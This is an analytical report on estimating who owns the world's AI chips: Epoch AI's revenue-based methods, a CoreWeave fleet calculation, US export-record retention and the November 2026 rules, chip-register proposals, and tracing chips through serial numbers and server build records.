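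Epoch AI scales Omdia's counts so that they total 45% of Nvidia's revenue, which means it uses only the ratios between companies from Omdia's data. It then averages the result with Bloomberg's figures and divides by 0.88, because data centers provided 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI had no new analyst figures, so it adjusted the shares itself to fit Nvidia's remarks and the companies' capital spending.

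| Company | Omdia's count of Nvidia chips, 2024 | Share of data-center revenue, 2024 | Share used for most of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | about 5% | 7–8% |

Omdia's numbers look low. Meta had planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers in 2024, about 50% more than Omdia estimates it bought. Meta may have fallen short of its plan, but Omdia's figures for Nvidia's total sales that year were also well below Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suspects that Omdia's figures covered only part of the year. If so, the ratios may still be sound, provided that the missing months were similar to the rest.

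### Capital spending as a check

Large companies publish their capital spending, and a buyer cannot have spent more than that on Nvidia hardware. This comparison can test estimates of a buyer's share, and it works best for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia. If Meta had kept its 11% share in 2025, it would have spent about $21 billion with Nvidia, or 30% of its $72 billion capital budget. Epoch AI found that this would be a smaller portion of the budget than in 2024, which is unlikely for a company rapidly building AI data centers. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to 13%, or about $25 billion, which is 35% of the budget.

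This check tests only plausibility, and quite a few other percentages would pass it. Epoch AI also sketched a more direct model that estimates each company's Nvidia spending from its capital budget. That model gave only 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Using those figures would lower the hyperscalers' total by five percentage points.

Capital spending is less informative for the others. Amazon's budget includes warehouses for its retail business, and Google's includes data centers full of TPUs. Oracle leases its buildings and says the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on equipment. It spent about half as much as Meta, which would suggest a share of around 6%, but Epoch AI raised the estimate to 7–8% because so little of Oracle's spending went on buildings.

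Press reports of individual orders help rule out extreme estimates of each owner's share. One outlet reported that by January 2025 Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, about 5% of Nvidia's data-center revenue for the year. Some customers later canceled or delayed orders because the racks overheated. Other reports are harder to use. The *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for one site in Texas, or $100,000 per chip, at least twice the usual price. The sum may also cover a later expansion or equipment other than chips.

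Nvidia's new revenue split is a better test of the combined share, because Epoch AI made its estimates in April 2026, before Nvidia published the split. In fiscal 2026, Hyperscale revenue was about $111 billion of $194 billion, or 57%. Epoch AI's combined share for the same year also averages about 57%, including a lower figure of 53% that it assumed for the last quarter. The annual share therefore holds up well, unless Nvidia's category covers different companies from Epoch AI's. The quarterly shares are much less reliable, and the split doesn't test the shares of individual companies.

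### Correcting for volume discounts

Large buyers pay less per chip, so their share of chips is higher than their share of revenue. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay around 5–10% less for servers than neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, the correction is:

*chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)*

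With *h* at 50%, a 5% discount gives a correction factor of 1.03 and a 10% discount gives 1.06. Suppose a hyperscaler provided 20% of the revenue from the 2.67 million H100s and H200s sold in 2024. Its estimated share would be 534,000 chips without the correction and between 548,000 and 564,000 with it. Epoch AI also assumes that American hyperscalers bought none of the slower chips made for China, which raises their estimated share of Nvidia's computing power a little further.

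The method assigns chips to owners when Nvidia books the sale, so some of the chips credited to Microsoft in the latest quarter may still be in a Taiwanese server factory.

### Chips from other makers

Owners of other chips are mostly easier to identify. Epoch AI assigns Trainium chips to Amazon, TPUs sold through 2025 to Google, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. For AMD, it again has to rely on Omdia. Omdia's figures imply that in 2024 Meta bought about half of the MI300X, AMD's main AI chip, while Microsoft bought 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI doubts that two buyers took 80% of a product, so it treats those shares as high-end estimates. It estimates Meta's 2025 share at 30% to 60%.

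### CoreWeave, worked from its filings

Outsiders can rarely estimate a company's fleet of AI chips without starting from Nvidia's revenue, but they can for CoreWeave, the largest neocloud. It is a listed company that does little except rent out AI chips, and its filings give both chip counts and electrical capacity. Epoch AI interprets that capacity as the power available to computing equipment, excluding power for cooling the building.

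CoreWeave had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. It therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, nearly all of them H100s and H200s:

*290,000,000 watts ÷ 197,000 chips = about 1,472 watts per chip*

An H100 itself is rated at 700 watts, and the rest goes to the server's other parts and the network. Epoch AI gets almost the same figure, 1,454 watts per chip, by adding 14% for other equipment to the rated power of an H100 server.

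At the end of 2025 CoreWeave had 850 megawatts of power but published no chip count. Dividing 850 megawatts by 1,472 watts per chip gives 577,000 chips. That is too many, because most of the chips CoreWeave added in 2025 were Blackwells, which need more power. Epoch AI puts the two main Blackwell models at 2,080 and 2,258 watts per chip. It assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and installed them about three months after Nvidia booked the sale, with that delay falling to about five weeks by the end of the year. Under those assumptions, the 490 megawatts added in 2025 powered about 247,000 chips, and the whole fleet came to about 497,000.

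The assumed mix of chips affects the estimate less than one might expect. CoreWeave would have added 333,000 chips if every new one had been an H100, and 217,000 if every one had been the Blackwell model that draws the most power. Its total fleet would therefore be between 467,000 and 583,000 chips.

Computing power is less certain. Epoch AI estimates 781,000 H100e for CoreWeave's fleet and checks this against OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, where it estimates 864 H100e per megawatt. At that rate CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would hold 734,000 H100e, 6% less, but Abilene uses Blackwells, which provide more computing power per megawatt than the H100s in CoreWeave's older 360 megawatts. For the 490 megawatts added in 2025, the Abilene rate gives about 423,000 H100e, some 20% below Epoch AI's estimate for those chips. The two sites may differ in how fully they use their power, or one of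 the estimates may be off.

CoreWeave had probably also bought chips for capacity it had not yet opened. Epoch AI puts these at 79,000 and adds them to 249,000 chips from before 2025 and 247,000 from 2025. These figures add up to 575,000, but Epoch AI gives a total of about 520,000.

The 79,000 is most likely the mistake. Epoch AI expected CoreWeave to add 145–200 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, and to have bought about 40% of the chips for it by the end of 2025. That 40% is 58–80 megawatts, enough for 26,000–38,000 Blackwells, while the full 145–200 megawatts would hold about 79,000. The figure seems to cover the whole quarter's chips instead of the 40% bought early. The increase in computing power fits this explanation. Epoch AI's total rises by 71,000 H100e, from 781,000 to 852,000, which is about 28,000 Blackwells at 2.5 H100e each. A total of 520,000 to 535,000 chips is much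 more plausible than 575,000.

This calculation would work for few other neoclouds because it needs a chip count and a power figure for the same date, and private companies do not have to publish either.

### The chips with no named owner

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own around 60% of Nvidia's computing power, and that roughly a quarter belongs to owners it cannot list. Nvidia accounted for about 65% of the H100e sold in the last quarter of 2025. If it had the same share of all 20 million H100e sold by the end of that year, its chips provided 13 million H100e, and the hyperscalers would have 7.8 million of them. CoreWeave has 852,000, Elon Musk's xAI has about 550,000, and Chinese customers who bought through official channels have about 400,000. That leaves about 3.4 million H100e, or 26% of Nvidia's total, which could be 3.4 million chips if they were all H100s or 1.4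 million if they were all Blackwells.

Dozens of neoclouds may own most of the remainder. Some of them also run the sovereign AI projects, so the two categories overlap. Tesla can be identified as an owner because it told investors it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. The remainder also includes chips smuggled into China, because Epoch AI assumes that none came from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI.

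The remainder has probably grown since. In the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, which ended in October 2026, Nvidia's data-center revenue was $272 billion, more than in all of the previous year. Hyperscale customers provided 54% of it, down from 57%. Other customers spent $125 billion, compared with about $83 billion in all of fiscal 2026. After the discount correction, hyperscalers would have received about 56% of the new chips, so their share of the total stock is probably now slightly below 60%. It is unclear how much of the $125 billion came from CoreWeave and xAI.

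Published figures for the hyperscalers' share are sometimes higher than the 60% for Nvidia alone because they cover all chip makers. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips account for much of the difference between 60% and 71%.

An error in April 2026 showed how easily the remainder can change. Epoch AI released its ownership data on 6 April, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nine days later, Epoch AI (2026) corrected the data because the program had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category and had counted about 1 million H100e twice. The mistake made the world total about 5% too high. On the rough figures above, it would have made the number of chips without a named owner nearly 30% too high,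 at 4.4 million H100e instead of 3.4 million. The correction also probably explains why Epoch AI at first reported that the hyperscalers held about two-thirds of the world's computing power, since taking 5% off the total raises that share to 70%.

This kind of error is fairly easy to catch, because the owners' chips must add up to total sales. Giving one owner too large a share is harder to detect, because the total stays the same. For example, if Oracle's true share were three percentage points lower than Epoch AI assumes, about 390,000 H100e would move from Oracle to the remainder.

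### Owners, tenants and landlords

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists rented chips under the cloud company, so the chips OpenAI uses are mainly under Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and those Anthropic uses are under Amazon and Google. Cloud companies also rent from one another. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from neoclouds and then rents them out to its own customers. Meta, which has no cloud business, rents from Google and CoreWeave.

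The difference between owning and renting chips can matter a great deal for export controls. Some Chinese companies reportedly rent advanced American chips in other countries, a practice US rules still allowed in early 2026. ByteDance, for example, is a customer of Oracle's AI cloud. The chips it rents there count as Oracle's, so a search for chips owned by Chinese companies would not find them.

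In September 2026 Epoch AI released separate estimates of the computing power that five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Adding these to the ownership figures would count the same chips twice. The OpenAI estimate, at least, also does not confirm the sales estimates, because it uses Nvidia's sales mix to convert OpenAI's annual power figures into chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

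Some developers are starting to own chips themselves, so from 2026 on it will no longer be safe to assume that Google owns every TPU. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom has spoken of one gigawatt of TPU capacity for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity would take about 600,000 chips, between 10% and 20% of the year's expected TPU production.

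Ownership can also be shared. Outside investors own part of xAI's second large data center, but Epoch AI credits all the chips there to xAI. The company that owns a building may also neither own nor use the chips inside. At Abilene, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, OpenAI uses them, and Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the site.

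## Which records a government can obtain, and for how long

A government can order companies to produce their invoices, so it can identify many of the owners that analysts have to leave in the "Other" category. Which records it can get depends on where the company is and how old the records are.

Access to records of chip sales varies a lot. Anyone can read what companies publish, such as Nvidia's annual report, and anyone who pays can search the customs and shipping records that data vendors collect and resell. Export filings and license applications go to a government, which normally keeps them confidential. Everything else stays with private companies until an official with the right legal power demands it. For the United States, the main records are these:

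| Record | Holder | Content | Who can get it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual and quarterly reports | Company, stock-market regulator | Revenue, shares of large customers | Anyone | No set limit |
| Commercial trade data | Data vendors | Shipper, buyer, description of goods | Anyone who pays | Vendor's choice |
| Electronic export filing | Census Bureau, exporter | Parties, goods, quantity, value | Federal agencies | Exporter's copy: five years from export |
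| Export license application | Commerce Department, applicant | Buyer, model, quantity | Commerce Department, Congress | Applicant's copy: five years from the last relevant event |
| Export contracts, invoices, letters | Exporter | Buyer, price, often a delivery address | Federal agencies, on demand | Five years from the last relevant event |
| Carrier's papers | Carrier | Route, delivery address | Federal agencies, on demand | Five years from export |
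| Server build record | Server maker | Numbered parts in each server | Federal agencies, if the maker is within US reach | Maker's choice, unless it belongs to an export file |
| Invoice for a sale inside the US | Seller | Buyer, quantity, address | Investigators with a subpoena | No minimum in export law |

### The five-year duty

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting goods that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. According to the freight company C.H. Robinson, Part 762 of the EAR requires companies to keep many kinds of documents about their exports, including contracts, correspondence, notes and books of account.

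The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 762.6 Period of retention* sets a retention period of five years. The period starts at the export from the United States, any known reexport, transfer, transshipment or diversion of the item, or the end of the transaction, whichever is latest. A BIS rule of November 2026 amended Part 762, but summaries of the rule by the National Law Review and the law firm Katten mention no change to the five years.

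Under a separate rule, everyone involved in an export, including the carrier, must keep the shipping documents for five years from the date of export, according to Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 30.10*. Later resales do not extend that period.

Suppose an exporter ships a server with eight A100s from California to Singapore in June 2021, and later learns that the buyer resold it in March 2024. The carrier could throw away its proof of delivery in June 2026, but the exporter must keep its file until March 2029. If the deal ended with delivery and the exporter never learns of the resale, it can throw away its file in June 2026 too. An exporter that asks its customers no questions therefore has to keep its records for less time.

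Exporters must also file electronically with the government for most shipments worth more than $2,500 and for anything that needs a license. Federal law exempts these filings from public disclosure unless the Commerce Secretary decides that secrecy would be against the national interest. Enforcement agencies can use the individual filings, while the public sees only totals. The rule that C.H. Robinson quotes also lets the Census Bureau, customs officers and BIS demand the invoices, orders, packing lists and letters behind a filing at any time within the five years.

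BIS has wider powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. It can subpoena records and testimony, and it can check buyers abroad before it grants a license and after the goods arrive. Unlike a subpoena to the exporter, these end-use checks count as owner cooperation, because they need the host government's consent and a holder who lets inspectors in.

### Which shipments are already too old

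Nvidia began shipping the A100 in May 2020 and the H100 in late 2022. On 1 December 2026, the five-year retention period reached back to 1 December 2021. Exporters may therefore have destroyed their files on about the first 18 months of A100 exports, unless they knew of a later transfer or the transaction ended later. No H100 records are five years old yet, and the earliest will be in the last months of 2027. For any of the 2.67 million H100s and H200s sold in fiscal 2025 that were exported, most records will reach five years during 2029.

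The loss of the early A100 files is a bigger problem for counting chips than for enforcing export controls. The United States did not restrict these chips until August 2022, when it told Nvidia that exports to China would need a license. In 2021, a company could legally ship an A100 directly to China. But anyone trying to count every A100 would now have to rely on companies that kept their files longer than required.

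BIS can stop further losses of records simply by requesting them. If an agency asks about a shipment before the five years are up, the exporter must keep all the related records until it has written permission to destroy them, according to Shipping Solutions, which sells export software. A request sent before late 2027 would preserve nearly all the H100 records.

### Where the power stops

Many AI chips never enter the United States. A server maker in Taiwan can install Nvidia boards and ship the finished server to Malaysia without making any US export filing. US rules still apply to the chips under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. A restricted chip remains restricted after someone builds it into a foreign server, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

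BIS can have authority over a chip without being able to get a distributor's records. A foreign distributor that wants more Nvidia hardware has good reason to answer BIS, which can cut off its supply. A company that bought used servers from that distributor's customer, and has no business in the United States, has much less to lose by refusing. Each resale tends to move the chip further from anyone BIS can pressure.

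Sales inside the United States leave no export filing. Most of the chips came from Asia, so there should be a customs entry for the import, and importers generally have to keep their entry records for five years. That entry may name a server maker or distributor instead of the final owner. Investigators can use a subpoena to find out who that owner is, but they first need a case to justify it, and an ordinary domestic sale breaks no export rule.

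American officials can obtain almost no records of who buys chips designed and sold in China. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators there in the first half of 2026, according to *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion article by a former congressman. American officials cannot compel Huawei to disclose who bought them. TSMC has records of the dies it made for Huawei's intermediaries, but these would not identify the buyers of the finished chips.

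### Malaysia and Singapore

Some of the missing records are in countries that have their own reasons to collect them. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship advanced AI chips of US origin. In November 2026, its trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysian officials could then subtract permitted exports from imports to work out how many chips should still be in the country. Because the data centers would report their own imports, officials would need customs entries to catch a company that left some out. It is unclear whether the disclosure requirement will cover chips imported before it takes effect.

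Singapore has relied on its fraud laws. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and a minister said they might contain Nvidia chips. The case depended on the suppliers' records of what the buyers had told them, which the buyers did not control.

### Licenses for sales to China

The United States now has unusually detailed records of planned sales to China. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the Trump administration agreed to allow H200 exports to China in return for 25% of the proceeds. The January 2026 rule that capped these exports also required testing by an independent US laboratory, so each licensed shipment should leave both an import and an export record.

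License files are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish data from them. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included about 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

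An approval only sets an upper limit on deliveries. Hindustan Times notes that the files marked those orders as "not shipped", and Nvidia says it has stopped sending licensed Hopper products to China. Treating approvals as sales could mean counting nearly 880,000 chips in China that may never have arrived. License files also omit sales made before a license was required, such as the roughly one million H20s Nvidia sold to China in 2024.

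### The rule of November 2026

The most important change for chips already sold took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts the supply of chips to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

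*H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832*

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H100s*

That is about 95 standard servers, so many medium-sized data centers could exceed it.

The rule can apply to a chip that has been in the same rack for years. If a data center starts renting computing power above the limit to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its permission, even if the chip's current owner had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that data centers already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". A data center that stays below the limit has nothing to file under this part of the rule, so most of its older chips would remain unrecorded.

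BIS now also expects suppliers to obtain and keep evidence of how a foreign data center checks its customers. If the data center refuses to provide it, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping, or BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data center may therefore have to explain who uses the chips it already has before it can buy more.

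The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, so a server sold in 2023 can need a license if it is later transferred. Recipients with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month to BIS. According to the National Law Review, those reports must give the parties and their parents, the final destination, the product, its performance, the quantity and the date. The list does not include serial numbers, which would identify individual chips.

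A court might narrow which records the government can obtain. BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023, a claim the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with some disbelief. If BIS is right, it can seek records of rentals going back several years. Katten reports that BIS is encouraging companies to come forward voluntarily, although a company that could be harmed by doing so may prefer to wait for a ruling.

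### The Chip Security Act and other bills

The Chip Security Act is not yet law. Congress is considering adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, and Rehman expects the final text in December. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee have each passed a version of the defense bill. But control of both chambers is about to change, and disputes over defense spending and Iran make the bill's passage uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

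The main duty in the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would miss chips that stay where they are, but another provision might do more. It would require chipmakers to report credible signs of diversion to the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If the final wording covers older products, chipmakers could have to report a repair request from a country where the chip should not be.

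Mast's own bill, which his committee backed 42 to 2 in January, would require licenses for exports and for later transfers abroad. It would not cover chips that stay where they are, either.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act could be more useful for old sales. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House. It would pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines resulting from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A former employee of a distributor might know about a sale whose official file is gone, and BIS has few other ways to reach such people abroad.

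### Should there be a chip register?

None of these measures would create a full list of chips and their owners. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued for one before the 2024 US election. Chipmakers would register each advanced chip they produced, and owners would report each transfer. The government could then see which organizations were accumulating computing power, and smugglers would have to explain missing chips. Rules for military equipment already require American organizations to report certain transfers.

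Critics object first to the cost. A Townhall article compares the current bills to the 1998 law that put commercial satellites under arms-export rules, after which foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites free of American parts. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, adds that law-abiding companies would bear most of the burden while smugglers carried on. Convergence Analysis replies that the government would need to deal with only two or three chipmakers. That was truer when Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market. Google's TPUs now also go to outside owners, but the list of manufacturers is short even with Google, Broadcom and Amazon included, so registering production should be cheap. Recording resales would cost more because it involves thousands of companies, and Convergence Analysis itself calls BIS "severely underfunded".

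The satellite comparison is less convincing for a register than for the bills it was aimed at, because a register would not stop any sale. But it would make later restrictions easier to impose, as Convergence Analysis acknowledges, and a foreign buyer could reasonably take that into account.

Privacy worries are strongest for systems in which chips report their own location. Hoefer warns that these could be hacked and could reveal sensitive sites. A register of sales needs no signal from the chip, so it avoids most of the hacking risk, though a stolen copy would still show who owns what. Convergence Analysis expects American allies to object to Washington monitoring sales between foreign companies. Each country could instead keep its own register and share entries only in an investigation, but that would work badly where a government tolerates smuggling. Hoefer prefers closer monitoring of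 who acquires advanced chips and tighter oversight of resellers. Both would need many of the same records as a register.

A register would also contain trade secrets. Nvidia does not name its largest customers, and a register would record who they are, how much they buy and how fast they are expanding. Mast's release gave competitors the names of Chinese buyers and the quantities approved for them, which weakens the usual argument that the government already holds such information in export filings and keeps it confidential. Unless a register had stricter limits on disclosure than license files have, companies would have good reason to fight it.

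Sellers could use their own files to add many of the older chips to a new register, at least for the first buyer. For exported H100s, the law requires sellers to keep those files until at least late 2027.

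## Following chips into servers by build records and serial numbers

An invoice can show that a cloud company bought 400 servers without showing which chips were inside. That is often enough to estimate who owns what. But an investigator who finds an H100 where it shouldn't be will want to know who first bought that particular chip, and an analyst who combines several companies' files has to avoid counting one chip twice. Both need to match the numbers that different companies recorded for the same part.

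### The numbers on a chip, a server and a rack

The easiest number to find is the serial number of the board or module that holds the chip. Every Nvidia GPU has a label with this number and a bar code, according to an Nvidia guide (2023). Nvidia's programming reference *Device Queries* explains that software can also read the number if the product has an InfoROM, a small store of permanent data on the board.

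The serial number belongs to the board, though, and a board can hold more than one chip. Nvidia warns in the manual for nvidia-smi, its GPU monitoring tool, that GPUs on the same board may share a serial number. A GB200 module holds two GPUs. If they share a number, a complete list of the serial numbers in a 72-GPU rack has only 36 entries, and anyone who counts each entry as one GPU will miss half of them.

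The GPU itself has two other identifiers. One is the UUID, a long string that is unique and permanent but does not appear on any label. The other is a 64-bit device identifier, which Nvidia guarantees to be unique. Only software can read these two, so the chip has to be installed and powered.

Nvidia also burns a different secret cryptographic key into the fuses of each H100 and issues a certificate that lets others check that Nvidia made the device. The security hardware behind this was new with the Hopper generation, so A100s don't have it.

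Servers have their own serial numbers, which Dell calls service tags. For systems built from trays, nvidia-smi also reports the serial number of the chassis that holds the chip, along with the chip's slot and tray. In a GB200 NVL72 the chassis is presumably the whole rack, so one reading could identify the rack a chip is in and its exact position there.

Some numbers that look like identifiers only give a GPU's position in a server. The index the driver gives a GPU can change when the server restarts, and the GPU's bus address can change when someone moves a card. An inventory that listed only these numbers would be useless for matching GPUs to records.

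### Which numbers survive a repair

| Identifier | Who can read it | If the module moves to another server and rack | If a new module takes its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module serial number | People and software | Goes with the module | New number |
| UUID and 64-bit identifier | Software | Go with the module | New numbers |
| Key in the chip's fuses | Software, through the certificate | Goes with the module | New key |
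| Server serial number | People and software | Stays behind | Same number |
| Rack serial number, slot and tray | Software, and people for the rack | Stay behind | Same numbers |

After a module is swapped, the server keeps its serial number but no longer matches its original build record. A list of servers would show no change, but a list of modules would still include the removed module and omit its replacement unless the repairer reported the swap.

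A repairer could also move the chip from a damaged board to a good one. The key would move with the chip but the label would stay on the old board, so the pairing of label and key would no longer match the factory's record. This is probably rare, but it is a reason to record more than one identifier for each chip.

Some repairs can cause a security check to fail without changing any identifying numbers. Before sending a Hopper chip back for replacement, technicians can run diagnostics that permanently switch off faulty memory channels by programming fuses. According to an Nvidia advisory, this changes the physical measurements that the chip reports, which causes older drivers to report a failed check. An inspector who saw this failure would have to rule out a repair before suspecting tampering.

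### What a build record holds

A server maker's workers can scan the bar code on each part as they fit it, and the factory's test software can read many of the numbers again once the server is running. The build record usually begins with the server's serial number, model, order number and build date. It then lists the main parts with their own numbers, such as the GPU modules, the baseboard that connects them, processors, drives, network cards and power supplies. The maker wants this information for its own purposes, such as finding out which customers have power supplies from a faulty batch.

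The factory can also collect GPU serial numbers through a management controller, a small separate computer inside the server. Nvidia shows where Dell, HPE and Lenovo controllers list them, but says some servers have no such controller and some controllers can't read a GPU's serial number. On newer servers, a standard interface called Redfish can return serial numbers, part numbers and production dates for the baseboard and each GPU. Part numbers identify the product, so they should distinguish H100s from H200s, which revenue figures cannot do.

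Each server maker decides how much detail to keep in its build records. Nvidia sells many H100s already mounted on baseboards of eight, and a factory that buys them this way may record only the baseboard's serial number. Investigators would then need a list from whoever assembled the baseboard to identify the eight modules on it.

### Joining three lists

To follow chips to their first customers, investigators need the chipmaker's list of modules shipped, the server maker's list of modules by server, and the delivery list of servers by customer. They look up each module in the build records to find its server, then look up the server in the delivery list. In this invented example, the chipmaker shipped five modules:

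| Module (chipmaker's list) | Shipped to (chipmaker's list) | Server (build record) | Customer (delivery list) | Address (delivery list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-101 | Alder Servers | S-7 | Cedar Cloud | Data center, Dublin |
| M-102 | Alder Servers | S-8 | Delta Trading | Freight warehouse, Singapore |
| M-103 | Alder Servers | S-9 | No match | No match |
| M-104 | Alder Servers | No match | – | – |
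| M-105 | Birch Distribution | No match | – | – |

Joining the records fully traces only M-101. M-102 also has a customer and an address, but the customer is a trading company that took delivery at a freight warehouse and probably won't run the server there. M-103 went into a server that seems to be missing from the delivery list. M-104 may be a spare on a shelf, and M-105 left the chipmaker as a loose part, so Alder never handled it.

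The three lists come from at least two companies, and sometimes three or four, since a distributor may hold the delivery list. The monthly reports that BIS now requires for some shipments could not replace these lists, because the reports don't have to include serial numbers.

On a larger scale, again with invented numbers, the result for 100,000 modules might look like this:

| Where the modules went | Modules | First customer | Delivery address |
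|---|---|---|---|
| Branded servers, delivered to the user | 40,000 | The user | The user's site |
| Branded servers, delivered to a reseller | 5,600 | The reseller | The reseller's warehouse |
| Branded servers with no match in the delivery list | 2,400 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Servers built to a hyperscaler's own design | 45,000 | The hyperscaler | A regional depot |
| Loose modules sold to distributors | 5,000 | The distributor | The distributor's warehouse |
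| Spares | 2,000 | None yet | The server maker's depot |

Joining the records identifies a user for 85,000 of the modules but the user's own site for only 40,000, so the method is much better at showing who owns the chips than which buildings they are in. It would still improve a lot on revenue-based estimates, which leave about a quarter of Nvidia's computing power without a named owner. Most of the 5,600 modules sold through resellers could be traced one step further if the resellers kept their invoices.

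Build records can also be checked against the chipmaker's list. A module that appears in a build record but not on the list points to a typing error, a missing file or a counterfeit. If there are thousands of such modules, the chipmaker's list is incomplete, and so is any total based on it.

### What breaks the join

Hyperscalers account for the largest gap in the example. They often design their own servers and have them built by an ODM, which may label the machines with the customer's numbers instead of its own. The ODM knows its customer, so ownership is clear. But if it delivers whole racks to a depot, only the hyperscaler's records show which data center each rack went to. For Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, the problem starts a step earlier, because Google and Amazon may hold the master lists themselves.

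Loose modules and spares are comparatively few, but they are harder to follow. A small workshop that fits a loose module into a server may keep no build record. Spares leave the depot one or two at a time as replacement parts, and their new locations are in repair files, not build records.

Rebuilt servers cause double counting. Suppose a customer returns a server with eight modules, and the maker puts them into a different machine. The build files then contain 16 rows for those eight modules. An analyst can correct the count by keeping only the latest row for each module, provided the dates are reliable. If the owner moves modules between servers after delivery, the maker's files will not show it.

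Mismatched formats can ruin a join between two sets of records. Two of the sample serial numbers in Nvidia's guide begin with zeros, including 0321719078904. A spreadsheet that treats this as an ordinary number stores it as 321719078904, which doesn't match the original. Two others, 1560220011008 and 1560220012233, come from GPUs in the same machine. A spreadsheet may shorten both on screen to 1.56022E+12, and if someone then exports the file as plain text, the two chips can end up with the same number. Investigators can restore missing zeros because they know how long the number should be, but to recover digits lost in the shortened numbers, they would have to go back to the original file.

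A low match rate is therefore poor evidence of smuggling. In the example, one factory's formatting could explain all 2,400 modules without a delivery record. It would be sensible to check a few hundred unmatched numbers by hand before asking anyone where the servers went.

### Estimating a total from a few serial numbers

People without access to any company's files can sometimes estimate how many boards exist from the serial numbers on a few of them. Allied analysts in the Second World War estimated Germany's tank production from the numbers on captured tanks, so statisticians call this the German tank problem. If a maker numbers its boards 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an analyst sees a random sample of *k* boards with *m* as the highest number, the estimated total *N* is:

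*N = m + m/k − 1*

If the highest serial number in a sample of 20 boards is 95,000, the estimate is 95,000 + 4,750 − 1, or about 99,750. The 94,980 unseen numbers below 95,000 fall into 20 gaps with an average length of 4,749. The gap above the highest number is probably about as long, so the analyst adds another 4,749.

The estimate is precise for such a small sample. The total can't be below 95,000, and with 95% confidence it is no more than about 110,000. With 100 boards and the same highest number, that upper limit would fall to about 98,000. No estimate based on revenue or prices is nearly as precise, but this precision depends on the numbers being consecutive and every board being equally likely to turn up in the sample.

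### Do the assumptions hold for AI chips?

The closest evidence on consecutive numbering comes from a different product. A specification from Nvidia for the Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer module for robots and similar devices, describes a serial number of 13 digits. Three identify the manufacturer, two give the week, two give the year, and the last six count the modules built in that week. The serial numbers in Nvidia's guide for data-center GPUs also have 13 digits. Read in the Jetson format, they would mean:

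| Serial number in the guide | Manufacturer | Week and year | Number within the week |
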